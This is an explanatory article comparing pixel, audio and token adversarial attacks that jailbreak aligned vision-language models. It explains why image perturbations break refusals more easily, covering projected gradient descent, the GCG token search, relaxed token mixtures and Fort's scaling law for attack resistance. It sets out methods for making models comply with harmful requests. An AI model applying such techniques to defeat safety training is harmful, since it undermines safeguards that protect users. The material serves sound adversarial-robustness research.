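# Why pixel attacks on vision-language models are easier than text attacks: continuous input or the model's concepts

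## How pictures and words enter a language model

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Developers usually train the language model inside it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and researchers call a model trained this way "aligned". In 2023 several groups showed that optimising a picture's pixel values can make an aligned model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Optimising text in the same way worked less well or took more computing time. There are three proposed explanations. One is that pixel values, unlike words, vary almost continuously. Another is that a picture gives the attacker far more to adjust than a short string does. Finally, the weakness may lie in what the model has learned, in which case the picture is only a convenient way to exploit it.

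In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) gave harmful instructions and a photograph of a panda to MiniGPT-4, an open vision-language model built on the chatbot Vicuna. Across 100 sampled replies per instruction, the model mostly refused. They then altered the photograph, moving no pixel value by more than 16 of its 255 steps, and repeated the instructions without changing their wording or the model's weights (the numbers that training sets). This time the model mostly complied. They had optimised the photograph only to make a set of 66 derogatory sentences more probable, yet it also led the model to comply with quite different kinds of request. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, got the same reversal from pictures that started out as random noise.

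### From words and pixels to vectors

Text reaches a language model as tokens, items from a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues, 2021) describes *Frozen*, an early vision-language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The model looks up each token's embedding, a list of D numbers, in a table. The transformer, the large network that makes up the rest of the model, receives only the sequence of these embeddings and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. Those scores, turned into probabilities, determine the next token of the reply. At each position, a person typing into *Frozen* can therefore enter only 32,000 of the points in the D-dimensional embedding space.

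Pixels take another route. An image encoder, a separate network that has usually learned from images paired with captions, turns the grid of pixel values into a set of vectors. These seldom have the length that the language model expects, so a small adapter converts them. In LLaVA, the model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) present in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the adapter is a single matrix W:

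$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v)$$

Here X_v is the image, g the encoder, Z_v the encoder's output and H_v the vectors that go to the language model. The image path in *MiniGPT-4* (Zhu, Chen et al., 2023) also ends in one trained linear layer, and a picture of 224 by 224 pixels comes out as 32 vectors. *Frozen* used two vectors. The vectors then go into the input beside the word embeddings. In MiniGPT-4 they sit between two markers in the user's turn, just before the written instruction.

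Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the whole arrangement in one line:

$$p(a \mid x, q) = f\left(a \mid [Z;\ \mathrm{emb}(q)]\right)$$

The language model f computes the probability of an answer a, given an image x and a question q, from one list of vectors that contains the adapted image vectors Z followed by the embeddings of the question. No step rounds Z to the nearest word. Zhu and colleagues call the image vectors a "soft prompt", meaning a prompt made of vectors that need not match any token. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) notes that the vocabulary table cannot translate these vectors into words.

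Pictures and words are often said to end up in "the same space", which means only that their vectors have the same number of dimensions and pass through the same weights. An image vector may lie in a region that no word vector occupies, and the language model will still process it. Lee and colleagues compared the average image vector with the average text vector by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity was 0.02 at the input, 0.46 by layer 12 of the language model and 0.91 by layer 77. This rise does not necessarily mean that the model gradually puts the picture into words. In *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and Ding (2026) replaced the image vectors in 13 models with random noise of the same magnitude. Accuracy on questions about the images fell by 38 to 50 percentage points,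 but the usual similarity scores hardly changed, because the language model's own weights push any input towards a few common directions.

### The aligned model behind both channels

Developers of early vision-language models often froze the language model, leaving its weights unchanged while they added vision. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues trained only the image encoder, using gradients. A gradient lists, for each number that goes into a calculation, how fast and in which direction the result changes when that number increases slightly. They passed the gradient of the caption error back through the frozen language model to the image vectors, then used it to adjust the encoder. A pixel attack also passes a gradient back through the language model, but carries it through the encoder to the pixels and changes the picture instead of the weights.

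To build MiniGPT-4, Zhu and colleagues froze both the image encoder and Vicuna and trained only the layer between them. As Qi and colleagues point out, MiniGPT-4 without a picture is therefore identical to the text-only Vicuna, including its refusals. This makes it useful for comparing text and image attacks, since the same aligned weights process both kinds of input. Because Vicuna was frozen, it had learned to refuse from text alone, and no later training taught it to refuse when image vectors were present.

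LLaVA gives a less clean comparison. Liu and colleagues froze the language model, Vicuna, while they fitted the adapter, but then trained Vicuna too, on 158,000 examples of instructions about images. If LLaVA behaves worse than Vicuna, the extra training may be as much the cause as the new image channel.

Most current systems depart even further from the frozen design. Lee and colleagues report that developers now usually train the encoder and the language model together, although their own system uses the older method, with an adapter of about 50 million parameters fitted to a frozen language model of 743 billion. Separate encoders remain common, and *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes a trillion-scale model that still has an encoder, an adapter and a language model in sequence. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studies the alternative, in which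 a simple projection feeds patches of the raw image straight to the language model. In all of these designs, the reply depends on the pixels through operations that a gradient can pass through, so the differences matter less for attacking a model than for explaining why the attack works. They matter for explanation because only a frozen design lets a researcher claim that the same unchanged text model responded to both the image and the text.

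### Adversarial examples and the attacker's objective

The altered panda is an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the standard definition: a natural-looking input that differs from a real one by a small, well-crafted change and makes the network give the wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which studied image classifiers, networks that assign a label to a picture. More than a decade later, an attack in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) makes a vision-language model mistake a military tank for an ambulance.

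Research on language models uses the term more loosely, because a person trying to get past a refusal doesn't need to hide the change. Qi and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues both ran attacks in which the picture could end up looking like anything. Researchers who do want to limit the change set a perturbation bound, written ε, which is the most that any pixel value may move. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains that the natural unit is 1/255 of the range, because ordinary digital images store each value in 8 bits and discard anything finer. A bound of 16/255 lets each value move up or down by at most sixteen of these steps.

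Nearly all experiments that compare pixel attacks with token attacks assume white-box access, meaning the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through it. This assumption is generous to the attacker, but it helps the comparison because the attacker has the same information about the model whether changing pixels or tokens.

Pixel attacks and token attacks can also share an objective. The attacker picks a short opening for the reply, one that agrees to the request, and searches for an input that makes this opening probable. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write the quantity to minimise as

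$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p\left(x^{*}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}\right)$$

where x with subscript 1 to n is the input and the starred sequence is the chosen opening of H tokens. The probability of the opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed as if the earlier ones had already appeared, so the logarithm turns the loss into a sum with one term per token. This is the cross-entropy loss that also trains language models. Suppose the opening has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.001, 0.9 and 0.9. The loss is about 7.1, and the first token accounts for 6.9 of it. If the attack raises that first probability to 0.8, the loss drops to about 0.4.

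These attacks target only the opening of the reply because, as both Zou and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues found, a model that has begun to comply usually carries on. According to Zou and colleagues, earlier attacks through images could often target only the first token. In text that is risky, since the search may find a string that cancels the original request, so that the model says "sure" to something harmless. They therefore chose an opening that restates the request. Qi and colleagues kept the same loss but used their 66 sentences as the target instead of an opening, which is one reason to be careful when comparing their figures with those of other groups.

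### Projected gradient descent

With the objective fixed, the pixel attacker needs a way to lower it. The usual method is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) established as a standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Each round updates the picture as follows:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^{t})\right)\right)$$

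The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value and keeps only its sign, up or down. Each value then moves by a small amount α in the direction that lowers the loss. The operator Π is the projection. It takes any value that has strayed beyond the allowed set S around the original picture x and puts it back on the edge, so that with a bound of 16/255 no value ever ends up more than sixteen steps from where it began. Then the round repeats. (Mądry and colleagues write a plus sign, because they wanted to raise a classifier's loss on the correct label. An attacker who wants a particular reply lowers the loss on that reply.)

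Such a simple procedure could have failed, because the loss of a deep network has many local optima and a search can get stuck in a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested this on classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs by restarting the procedure from 100,000 random points around the same image. The searches ended in different places but at nearly the same loss. Their experiments did not include language models, but they suggest why pixel attackers rarely need to worry about their starting point.

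An attacker who changes tokens can also compute a gradient. But a small step from one token's embedding almost always gives a vector that isn't any token's embedding, so the attacker can use the gradient only to choose which replacement tokens to try.

### Existence and findability

Why pixel attacks are easier than token attacks is a separate question from why inputs that break an aligned model exist at all. The continuity of pixel values affects how hard it is to search for such an input, but cannot by itself explain why one exists. If the model kept refusing whatever picture it was shown, projected gradient descent would find no successful attack.

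Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits but optimisation easily reaches. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images almost unreadable, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right. Optimised changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, so testing with random noise alone would have made the network seem robust.

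Carlini and colleagues found that existing token attacks mostly failed against Vicuna, which could mean that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were weak. To test the attacks, they built puzzles with known answers using GPT-2, an older and smaller language model. After the word "Barack", GPT-2 nearly always continues with "Obama", but if the earlier text has opened a bracket around a first name, a closing bracket becomes likely. They used brute force to collect many cases like this, in which rare preceding text produces an unusual next token, and then tested whether the attacks could find any text with the same effect. The better attack, ARCA, succeeded in 11.1% of cases, and in 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens as the puzzle required. GBDA succeeded in 3.1% and 9.5%. The attacks usually missed solutions that existed, so their failure against Vicuna was no evidence that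 it was robust. The test gives little information about how robust Vicuna is, because the targets were harmless and GPT-2 was not an aligned model.

Carlini and colleagues conjectured from this, and from the success of their picture attacks, that stronger token search would break aligned text models as well. The conjecture was reasonable, but a working picture proves only that some sequence of vectors makes the language model comply. Those vectors might lie far from every row of the embedding table, in which case no typed string would come near them. Zou and colleagues settled the matter the same year by finding strings that broke several aligned models, including Vicuna. Both pictures and text can therefore break these models. The remaining differences to explain are how much work it takes to find such inputs and how often a limited search succeeds.

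### What it means for a weakness to reflect the model's concepts

The argument over the third explanation depends on what "concept" means. Here it means a category that the model uses in handling ordinary inputs. Lee and colleagues give a simple example. They took a photograph of a dog on grass and looked at the vectors leaving the adapter, before the language model had processed them. A linear classifier trained on such vectors could separate the object from its background with a score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, so the vectors already encoded the category. For an aligned model, the category that matters most is presumably something like "a request I should refuse".

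A weakness can reflect the model's concepts in two ways. The attack may work through the model's categories, so that the picture makes the model represent a harmful request much as it would a harmless one. Or the weakness may show that the model's categories differ from ours, because it sorts ordinary inputs partly by patterns that people do not see or do not care about. Goodfellow and colleagues took the second view of image classifiers, which they thought were "not learning the true underlying concepts" and had built a Potemkin village that looks right only on naturally occurring data. Mądry and colleagues made the milder claim that the models do not learn the concepts in a robust manner. An early finding by Szegedy and colleagues supports both claims. A fair share of their adversarial examples also fooled networks trained on entirely separate data, which is hard to explain if each example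 exploits an accident of a single training run.

The rival view is that pixel attacks don't depend on the model's concepts. Optimisation may drive the input vectors into a region that neither text nor ordinary pictures reach, where training has not constrained the output. A model whose categories matched ours exactly could still break in that way. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves argued, without appeal to concepts, that in a roughly linear network many tiny changes to the input add up to one large change in the output. Both accounts could be true of the same picture.

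Choosing between the two explanations depends on whether the model also uses the pattern in the attack image when it handles ordinary inputs. Without that requirement, the claim about concepts would apply to every successful attack, since any such attack shows that the model and a human respond differently to something. The breadth of the panda image's effect doesn't settle the question either. Qi and colleagues liken their attack to prompt tuning, which adapts a frozen model to a task by optimising its input, and on their account the picture switches the model into a general "jailbroken" mode. That mode might be built from the categories Vicuna learned in training, or it might be a state that no ordinary conversation would produce.

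## The explanation from the continuous input

Carlini and colleagues say their pictures broke aligned models so easily because images come from a continuous domain, where they call adversarial examples "orders of magnitude simpler to create" than in text. Attacking through a picture avoids having to choose among separate tokens, or to optimise an embedding and then find a real token to match it. The results Carlini and colleagues report fit this account, since every pixel attack succeeded while the better token attack worked on Vicuna in at most 8% of cases.

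Qi and colleagues also attribute the ease of pixel attacks to the continuity of the visual input and its high dimensionality, meaning the large number of values an attacker can change. Their token attack, aimed at the same 66 sentences as the pixel attack, took about 12 times as much computation and ended at a higher loss. This comparison can't separate continuity from dimensionality, because images and token strings differ in both. Some later papers mention continuity alone. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, write that the ease of attacking vision models is "intrinsically tied to the continuous properties of the input space". *Position* (2025), a critique of research on attacking language models, gives the discreteness of text as a reason why gradient-based methods work less well on language models.

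The idea underneath is that an attacker can nudge a pixel value along the gradient but must swap a token whole.

### A toy example

Suppose a language model has two-dimensional embeddings and a vocabulary of three tokens: A at (0, 0), B at (1, 0) and C at (0, 1). The attacker controls one position in the input, and the loss at any point (x, y) is

$$L(x, y) = (x - 0.6)^2 + (y - 0.6)^2$$

The loss is zero at (0.6, 0.6) and rises in every direction from there. The attacker starts at A, where the loss is 0.72 and the gradient is (−1.2, −1.2), so increasing either coordinate lowers the loss at an initial rate of 1.2 per unit.

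If the attacker may use any point at all, a single step of gradient descent with step size 0.5 is enough:

$$(0, 0) - 0.5 \times (-1.2, -1.2) = (0.6, 0.6)$$

The loss there is 0. An attacker restricted to tokens can only move to B or C. The loss is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 at B and the same at C, so the lowest loss this attacker can reach is 0.52.

The gradient also gives a poor estimate of the loss after the jump. To estimate that loss, the attacker multiplies the gradient by the displacement and adds the result to the current loss. For the swap from A to B this gives 0.72 − 1.2 = −0.48, but the loss is a sum of squares and cannot be negative. The swap actually lowers the loss by only 0.2.

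The error in the estimate depends only on the distance moved. For a move of length d from A towards B, the estimated fall is 1.2d and the true fall is 1.2d − d². When d is 1/255, the size of one pixel step, the estimate is 0.00471 and the true fall is 0.00469. For the full swap, where d is 1, the estimate is 1.2 and the true fall is 0.2, so the estimate is six times too large.

The token attacker in this example has two problems. No token has a loss near zero, and the gradient is a poor guide to the loss of the tokens that do exist. The first problem is probably smaller in real attacks, because a string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can take about 10⁹⁰ forms, and Zou and colleagues did find strings that work. The example also makes the continuous attack look easier than it is, because the loss is perfectly bowl-shaped and the step size happens to be exactly right for it. Pixel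 attacks on real models need many steps, up to 500 for Carlini and colleagues and 5,000 for Qi and colleagues.

### Greedy coordinate gradient search

Zou and colleagues' method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), appends a string of tokens to the harmful request and improves the string by replacing one token at a time.

The method depends on taking gradients with respect to tokens. Looking up an embedding is the same as multiplying the embedding table by a "one-hot" vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the current token's place and 0 everywhere else. The loss therefore has a gradient for every entry in the list, including the entries of tokens that are not in the string. In the toy example, the gradients are 0 for A and −1.2 for B and C, the same as the estimated changes in loss.

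Each round of GCG begins with one backward pass, which yields such a list for every position in the string. At each position, the algorithm shortlists the tokens with the most negative entries. It then builds a batch of candidates, each made by replacing one token in the current string with a random token from that position's shortlist. A full forward pass on each candidate gives its true loss, and the candidate with the lowest true loss becomes the string for the next round.

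A fourth token, D at (2, 1), shows why the forward passes are necessary. The estimated loss after swapping A for D is 0.72 − 3.6 = −2.88, so D looks far better than B or C. But its true loss is 2.12, nearly three times the starting value. HotFlip, an older method that always takes the token with the best gradient score, would choose D. GCG would try all three and keep B or C. AutoPrompt, developed between the two, also tested several candidates, but only at one position chosen in advance. Zou and colleagues found that, with equal numbers of forward passes on Vicuna, AutoPrompt made the model produce an exact target string in 25% of cases and GCG in 88%.

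Most of GCG's computation goes into testing candidates. A full run in Zou and colleagues' experiments takes 256,000 trial forward passes. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), which uses GCG for the different task of recovering the prompt behind a given output, reports roughly 490,700 for its own runs. Carlini and colleagues' pixel attack took at most 500 steps, each with one forward and one backward pass. These counts exaggerate the difference in running time, since a computer can process many short candidates in parallel and a backward pass takes longer than a forward one.

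GCG uses forward passes to pick the best candidate from a shortlist, so the shortlist only has to contain a useful one. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces GCG's backward pass with a gradient predicted from the model's internal activations, but still computes each candidate's exact loss. The resulting strings were much more effective than random ones.

### How good the shortlist is on real models

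Experiments by Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Homotopy*, suggest that the toy example does not exaggerate how token gradients behave. They took 20 harmful requests, each followed by a string of extra tokens, and picked four positions in each string. At each position they recorded the true loss for every token in the vocabulary, which takes 2.56 million evaluations in total for a model with 32,000 tokens. They then ranked the tokens by true loss and by gradient, and scored the agreement between the two rankings with rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top of the lists.

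| Model | Ranking by gradient | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.517 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.506 | 0.50 |
| Mistral-v0.3 | 0.503 | 0.498 |
| Vicuna-v1.5 | 0.507 | 0.50 |

They report that the same score typically exceeds 0.90 for adversarial examples on image models. Their explanation, as in the toy example, is that an image attack stays inside a small region where a linear estimate is accurate, while the distance from one token to another can be large.

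If distance is the cause, an estimate that accounts for distance should do better. *Faster-GCG* (2024) tests this by penalising candidates far from the current token, which would push D down the list in the toy example. With the penalty, the agreement between predicted and true rankings reached 0.285, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The penalised estimate is better than the gradient alone but still far from reliable.

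The gradient can be useful even with a score barely above chance, because GCG needs only a few good tokens on its shortlist, not a correct ranking of the whole vocabulary. Wang and colleagues also compared GCG with a version that picks replacements at random. After 500 rounds, GCG had succeeded on 53.5% of requests to Llama-2 and 44.5% of requests to Llama-3, compared with 28.0% and 33.5% for random replacement. But a GCG round takes 85% longer. Given 1,000 rounds, which take slightly more time than GCG's 500, the random version reached 37.5% on Llama-2 and 47.0% on Llama-3. So for about the same running time, the gradient clearly helped on Llama-2 but made little difference on Llama-3.

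Wang and colleagues also prove that finding the best input string is NP-hard when nothing is assumed about the model, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their proof builds a small two-layer network whose inputs encode a type of logic puzzle already known to be hard. This result concerns the worst case, and a trained language model may be very different from that network. The success of GCG suggests that trained models are often easier to search.

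### Moving every pixel at once

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values across three colour channels, and projected gradient descent changes all of them in every round using a single gradient. This works because each change is tiny and affects the loss by nearly the estimated amount, so the estimates add up to roughly the right total. GCG changes one token per round. A token swap is a large change that alters the context for all the other positions, so two swaps that each lower the loss may not lower it together.

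Some token attacks try to recover this advantage by making the tokens temporarily continuous. *GhostPrompt* (2026), which searches for one text prompt that works with many different images, represents each position as a probability distribution over the vocabulary. The model receives a weighted mixture of embeddings, and the gradient can shift the weights at all positions together. At the end, the attacker has to replace each mixture with an actual token, which can raise the loss again. In the toy example with its original three tokens, an equal mixture of B and C sits at (0.5, 0.5), where the loss is only 0.02. Rounding the mixture to either token puts the loss back at 0.52.

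*GhostPrompt* uses a technique called Gumbel-Softmax to keep each mixture close to a single token during the search, which should reduce this loss. But GBDA, an earlier attack that uses the same technique, never produced an exact target string in Zou and colleagues' tests. The same group found that breaking the model was "a relatively trivial process" if they optimised the embeddings freely, without having to end with real tokens. They mention this only as an informal observation, but it favours the explanation from continuity, because the language model is the same and only the restriction to the vocabulary is removed.

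### Pixels are discrete too

Digital pictures are not strictly continuous, which is an objection to this explanation. Each value takes one of 256 levels, and Qi and colleagues count possible pictures on that basis. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this when they write of "(near) continuous-domain pixels". But pictures are still easier to attack than text, so a finite set of allowed values is not enough to make an input hard to attack.

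Gradients help an attacker change pixels because brightness levels are ordered and close together. Level 101 is only slightly brighter than level 100, so a gradient computed at level 100 is a fair guide to the effect of moving to a neighbouring level. Tokens are numbered too, but token 4,001 need not be related to token 4,000. If an image encoder began by replacing each of the 256 levels with its own randomly assigned vector, there would be just as many possible pictures, and each pixel would still have far fewer options than a token. But the attacker could no longer make small changes to a pixel's input and would have to search by trial swaps, as GCG does.

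Fine spacing also lets the attacker ignore the levels until the end, optimising with fractional pixel values and then rounding each to the nearest whole level. Rounding moves each value by at most 1/510 of the range, which is one thirty-second of the permitted change under a bound of 16/255. In the toy example, if the best point lay exactly halfway between two levels on both axes, rounding would raise the loss from 0 to about 0.000008, compared with 0.52 for rounding to a token. Attack images rounded this way generally still work. Rounding would seriously weaken the attack only if the changes were about one level in size.

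### Consequences for token search

If pixel attacks are easier because a continuous input is easier to search, a better way of searching over tokens should narrow the gap. Qi and colleagues found visual attacks easier, in line with the general intuition, but they caution that "there is no theoretical guarantee" and that future discrete optimisation might bring text attacks closer. They had good reason for caution, because their token attack used the AutoPrompt algorithm, which GCG outperformed within months.

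Token search has kept developing since then. *Claudini* (2026) compares 33 methods published between 2019 and 2026 and uses automated research to discover stronger ones. Lian and colleagues call the discreteness of text the core obstacle, but they report an average success rate of 99.71% on 26 open models with their own text attack. Much of their improvement comes from the objective. GCG aims for one fixed opening, while their search accepts any reply with the right meaning. This suggests that text attacks were hard partly because their target was needlessly narrow.

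The continuous-input explanation would be in doubt if token search could find nearly every solution known to exist and pixel attacks still succeeded much more often. Something else, such as the number of values the attacker controls, would then have to explain the remaining gap.

### Audio as a second continuous channel

If images are easy to attack because they are continuous, other continuous inputs should be easy to attack too. Carlini and colleagues expected audio to add new vulnerabilities, and Qi and colleagues conjectured the same for audio, lidar, depth maps and heat maps. Audio is the best studied of these. A recording is a long list of numbers, 16,000 per second in a common format, and an attacker can adjust each one slightly.

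In *I am bad*, Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) applied Qi and colleagues' method to sound with almost no changes. They attacked SALMONN, an open audio-language model built on a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. They used gradient descent to optimise recordings that made the same 66 derogatory sentences more probable, then played each recording to the model alongside 140 harmful text requests that it normally refused. Up to 65% of requests succeeded in the category closest to the 66 sentences, and the recordings also worked on other categories of harm. The model still answered simple reasoning questions almost as well as before. Gupta and colleagues describe the attacks as about as effective as Qi and colleagues' images, though the two were tested on different requests.

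These figures only partly support the explanation. The 65% is the best result from 178 experiments, and each category contained just 20 requests. More importantly, Gupta and colleagues did not run a token attack on SALMONN. They showed that gradient descent works through a second continuous channel, but the explanation also requires it to work better than token search on the same model.

Other audio attacks closely resemble pixel attacks. *Sparse Tokens Suffice* (2026) notes that most gradient-based attacks on audio models update the entire waveform at every iteration, just as projected gradient descent updates every pixel. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) also limits how far each value may move, but replaces the projection step with a change of variable. The optimiser adjusts an unrestricted number, and a smooth function converts it into a change that always lies within the limit. This works only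 if the input can take any value between the limits.

Some audio models, however, convert the continuous recording into discrete tokens before the language model receives it, and gradients do not pass through this conversion in the ordinary way. *JALMBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on audio models, describes an attack called AdvWave that first searches among discrete audio tokens and then constructs a waveform to match them.

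Even when gradients pass through, a continuous input does not guarantee that the search succeeds. Gupta and colleagues started some runs from random noise and others from silence. Runs from noise reached success rates above 30%, while runs from silence never got past 10% in 1,000 passes, and their loss hardly fell. Unoptimised random noise had a success rate of 8%. An attacker can take small steps from silence as easily as from noise, so something other than continuity must account for the difference.

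### What continuity leaves unexplained

Differences between models are also a problem for this explanation. Carlini and colleagues measured how far their attacks moved the picture from its random starting point, and found an average distortion of 0.86 for LLaVA against 2.5 to 3.9 for the other models. All of these models take continuous pixels, so LLaVA must be easier to attack because of how its developers built or trained it.

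The explanation also gives no reason to expect any particular content in a successful attack, since an optimiser that follows a gradient might end anywhere with a low loss. Gupta and colleagues could check the content of audio attacks on SALMONN because that model contains Whisper, a speech-recognition model whose transcriptions they logged during optimisation. People heard the altered recordings as noise, but Whisper often transcribed them as hostile remarks in the first person, and at certain points the success rate jumped just as the transcription turned especially unpleasant. This suggests that the optimiser had found something close to spoken language. But when they restricted the changes so that a listener would not notice them, the transcriptions stayed the same as for the original recordings, and the attacks still succeeded on 7% to 40% of requests.

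## The explanation from how much input the attacker controls

Images are larger than short text strings, as well as being continuous. If size explains the difference in difficulty, pixel attacks are easier because an image gives the attacker far more values to adjust than a string of a few dozen tokens does.

### The size of a picture and the size of a text

Bits give a common unit for comparing the two kinds of input. A bit is one yes-or-no choice, and an input's size in bits is the number of such choices needed to pick it out from all possible inputs. A 224 by 224 picture has 150,528 values, each with 256 possible levels, or 8 bits, so it holds about 1.2 million bits. If the attacker may move each value by at most 8/255 from the original picture, each has 17 possible levels, or about 4.1 bits, and the total falls to about 615,000 bits.

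Qi and colleagues make this comparison in a footnote, counting possible inputs instead of bits. Their picture has about $10^{362507}$ possible forms and occupies 32 positions in MiniGPT-4's input. A text of 32 words from a 10,000-word dictionary has $10^{128}$ possible forms, which is about 425 bits (32 × 13.3). The picture therefore holds about 2,800 times as many bits as a text that fills the same positions, and about 1,400 times as many under the bound of 8/255.

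These totals overstate what an attacker can use. They count two pictures that differ by one level in one pixel as separate inputs, though the model will almost certainly treat them alike. The totals also depend only weakly on the perturbation bound. An attacker who may change each value by at most one level still has about 239,000 bits, more than a third of what the much looser bound of 8/255 allows. Testing whether input size helps explain why pixel attacks are easier requires measuring how much control over the output each bit of input gives the attacker.

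### Fort's scaling law

Fort (2023) made this measurement on text-only models in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*. Fort hypothesizes that adversarial examples come from a mismatch between the size of the input the attacker controls and the size of the output the attacker wants to determine. An image classifier with 1,000 labels has an input of 150,528 values and an output of about 10 bits. With so many directions to move in and so few labels, a region for every label lies close to almost any picture. Image classifiers always have small outputs, so they can't be used to test what happens when the output is large. With a language model, the experimenter can vary the length of both the attacked input and the reply the attack has to produce.

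Fort took a random string of tokens as the context and let the attacker add any vector to the embeddings of the first *a* tokens. The attacker used gradient descent to make the model continue with a particular sequence of *t* tokens. The target was random too, so the model's knowledge of language could not help. For each value of *a*, Fort lengthened the target until the attack worked only half the time, and called that length $t_{\max}$. It grew in proportion to the number of embeddings under attack:

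$$t_{\max} = \kappa a$$

The attack multiplier κ is the number of output tokens the attacker can dictate by controlling one input embedding. It was about 128 for Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters.

Fort then changed the attacker's resources in two other ways. In some runs the attacker could alter only a fraction *f* of the numbers in an embedding. In others, a single change had to work in *n* different contexts at once and produce a different target in each. The law became

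$$t_{\max} = \kappa f \frac{a}{n}$$

and all twelve combinations that Fort tried on Pythia-1.4B fell on the same line. An attacker with an eighth of one embedding did about as well as an attacker with a whole embedding who had to hit eight targets together. This is good evidence that size matters in its own right, because every one of these attackers had continuous numbers to adjust and used the same search method. Only the amount of input per target changed.

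An attacked embedding can also control a reply that comes much later in the text. On the smallest Pythia model, Fort placed random tokens between the attacked embedding and the reply. Up to 100 tokens made no difference, and with 2,000 tokens in between, one embedding still controlled about eight tokens.

### Attack resistance

To compare models, Fort defines attack resistance, χ, as the number of input bits that the attacker must control to determine one bit of output:

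$$\chi = \frac{d\,p}{\kappa \log_2 V}$$

Here *d* is the number of dimensions in an embedding, *p* the number of bits that store each dimension, and *V* the size of the vocabulary. For Pythia-70m, one embedding has 512 dimensions of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. A token from its vocabulary of 50,304 carries 15.6 bits, so the 24.2 tokens that the attacker can dictate carry 378 bits. Dividing 8,192 by 378 gives 21.7, the value in Fort's table. (Elsewhere the paper puts the number of possible embeddings for a model of this width at $2^{2048}$. The correct figure is $2^{8192}$, and the slip does not affect the table.)

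No attacker can achieve a resistance below 1 against random targets. An embedding with $2^{8192}$ possible values can lead to at most that many different replies, so an attacker can dictate at most about 524 arbitrary tokens. The attack on Pythia-70m dictated 24, which is 21.7 times fewer.

| Model | Parameters | Embedding dimensions | Attack multiplier κ | Attack resistance χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
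| Pythia-70m | 70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160m | 160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410m | 410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3B | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3B | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories-33M | 33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

Fort calls the resistance "remarkably constant", at between about 16 and 25. That range fits the five Pythia models fairly well but none of the other three. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same number of parameters and equally wide embeddings, yet their resistances differ by a factor of nearly two. Even within the Pythia family, Fort's theory requires the largest model to have a larger multiplier than the next largest, because its embeddings are wider, but its multiplier is smaller.

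χ also depends on how many bits the computer uses to store each number. If Fort had run the same attack with 32-bit numbers and dictated the same number of tokens, χ would have doubled. Fort suspects that the models do not use all 16 bits, in which case the true resistance is lower than the table shows.

### Tokens and embeddings on the same model

Fort attacked Pythia-70m by replacing tokens. The search went through the first *a* tokens of a 40-token context one at a time, tried every vocabulary token at each position, and kept the one that made the target output most probable. The attack had to replace about 12 input tokens to control one output token, about 17 to control two, and about 33 to control four. Fort summarises this as a multiplier of 0.12, meaning that controlling each output token takes about 8 input tokens. An embedding attack on the same model controls 24 output tokens for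 each input position, roughly 200 times as many as the token attack.

Most of that difference disappears when the comparison is made in bits. An input token and an output token carry the same number of bits, so the resistance to token replacement is 1 divided by 0.12, or 8.3. Per bit, the token attack is about 2.6 times as efficient as the embedding attack. Fort finds this unsurprising because the model was trained on tokens, not arbitrary vectors.

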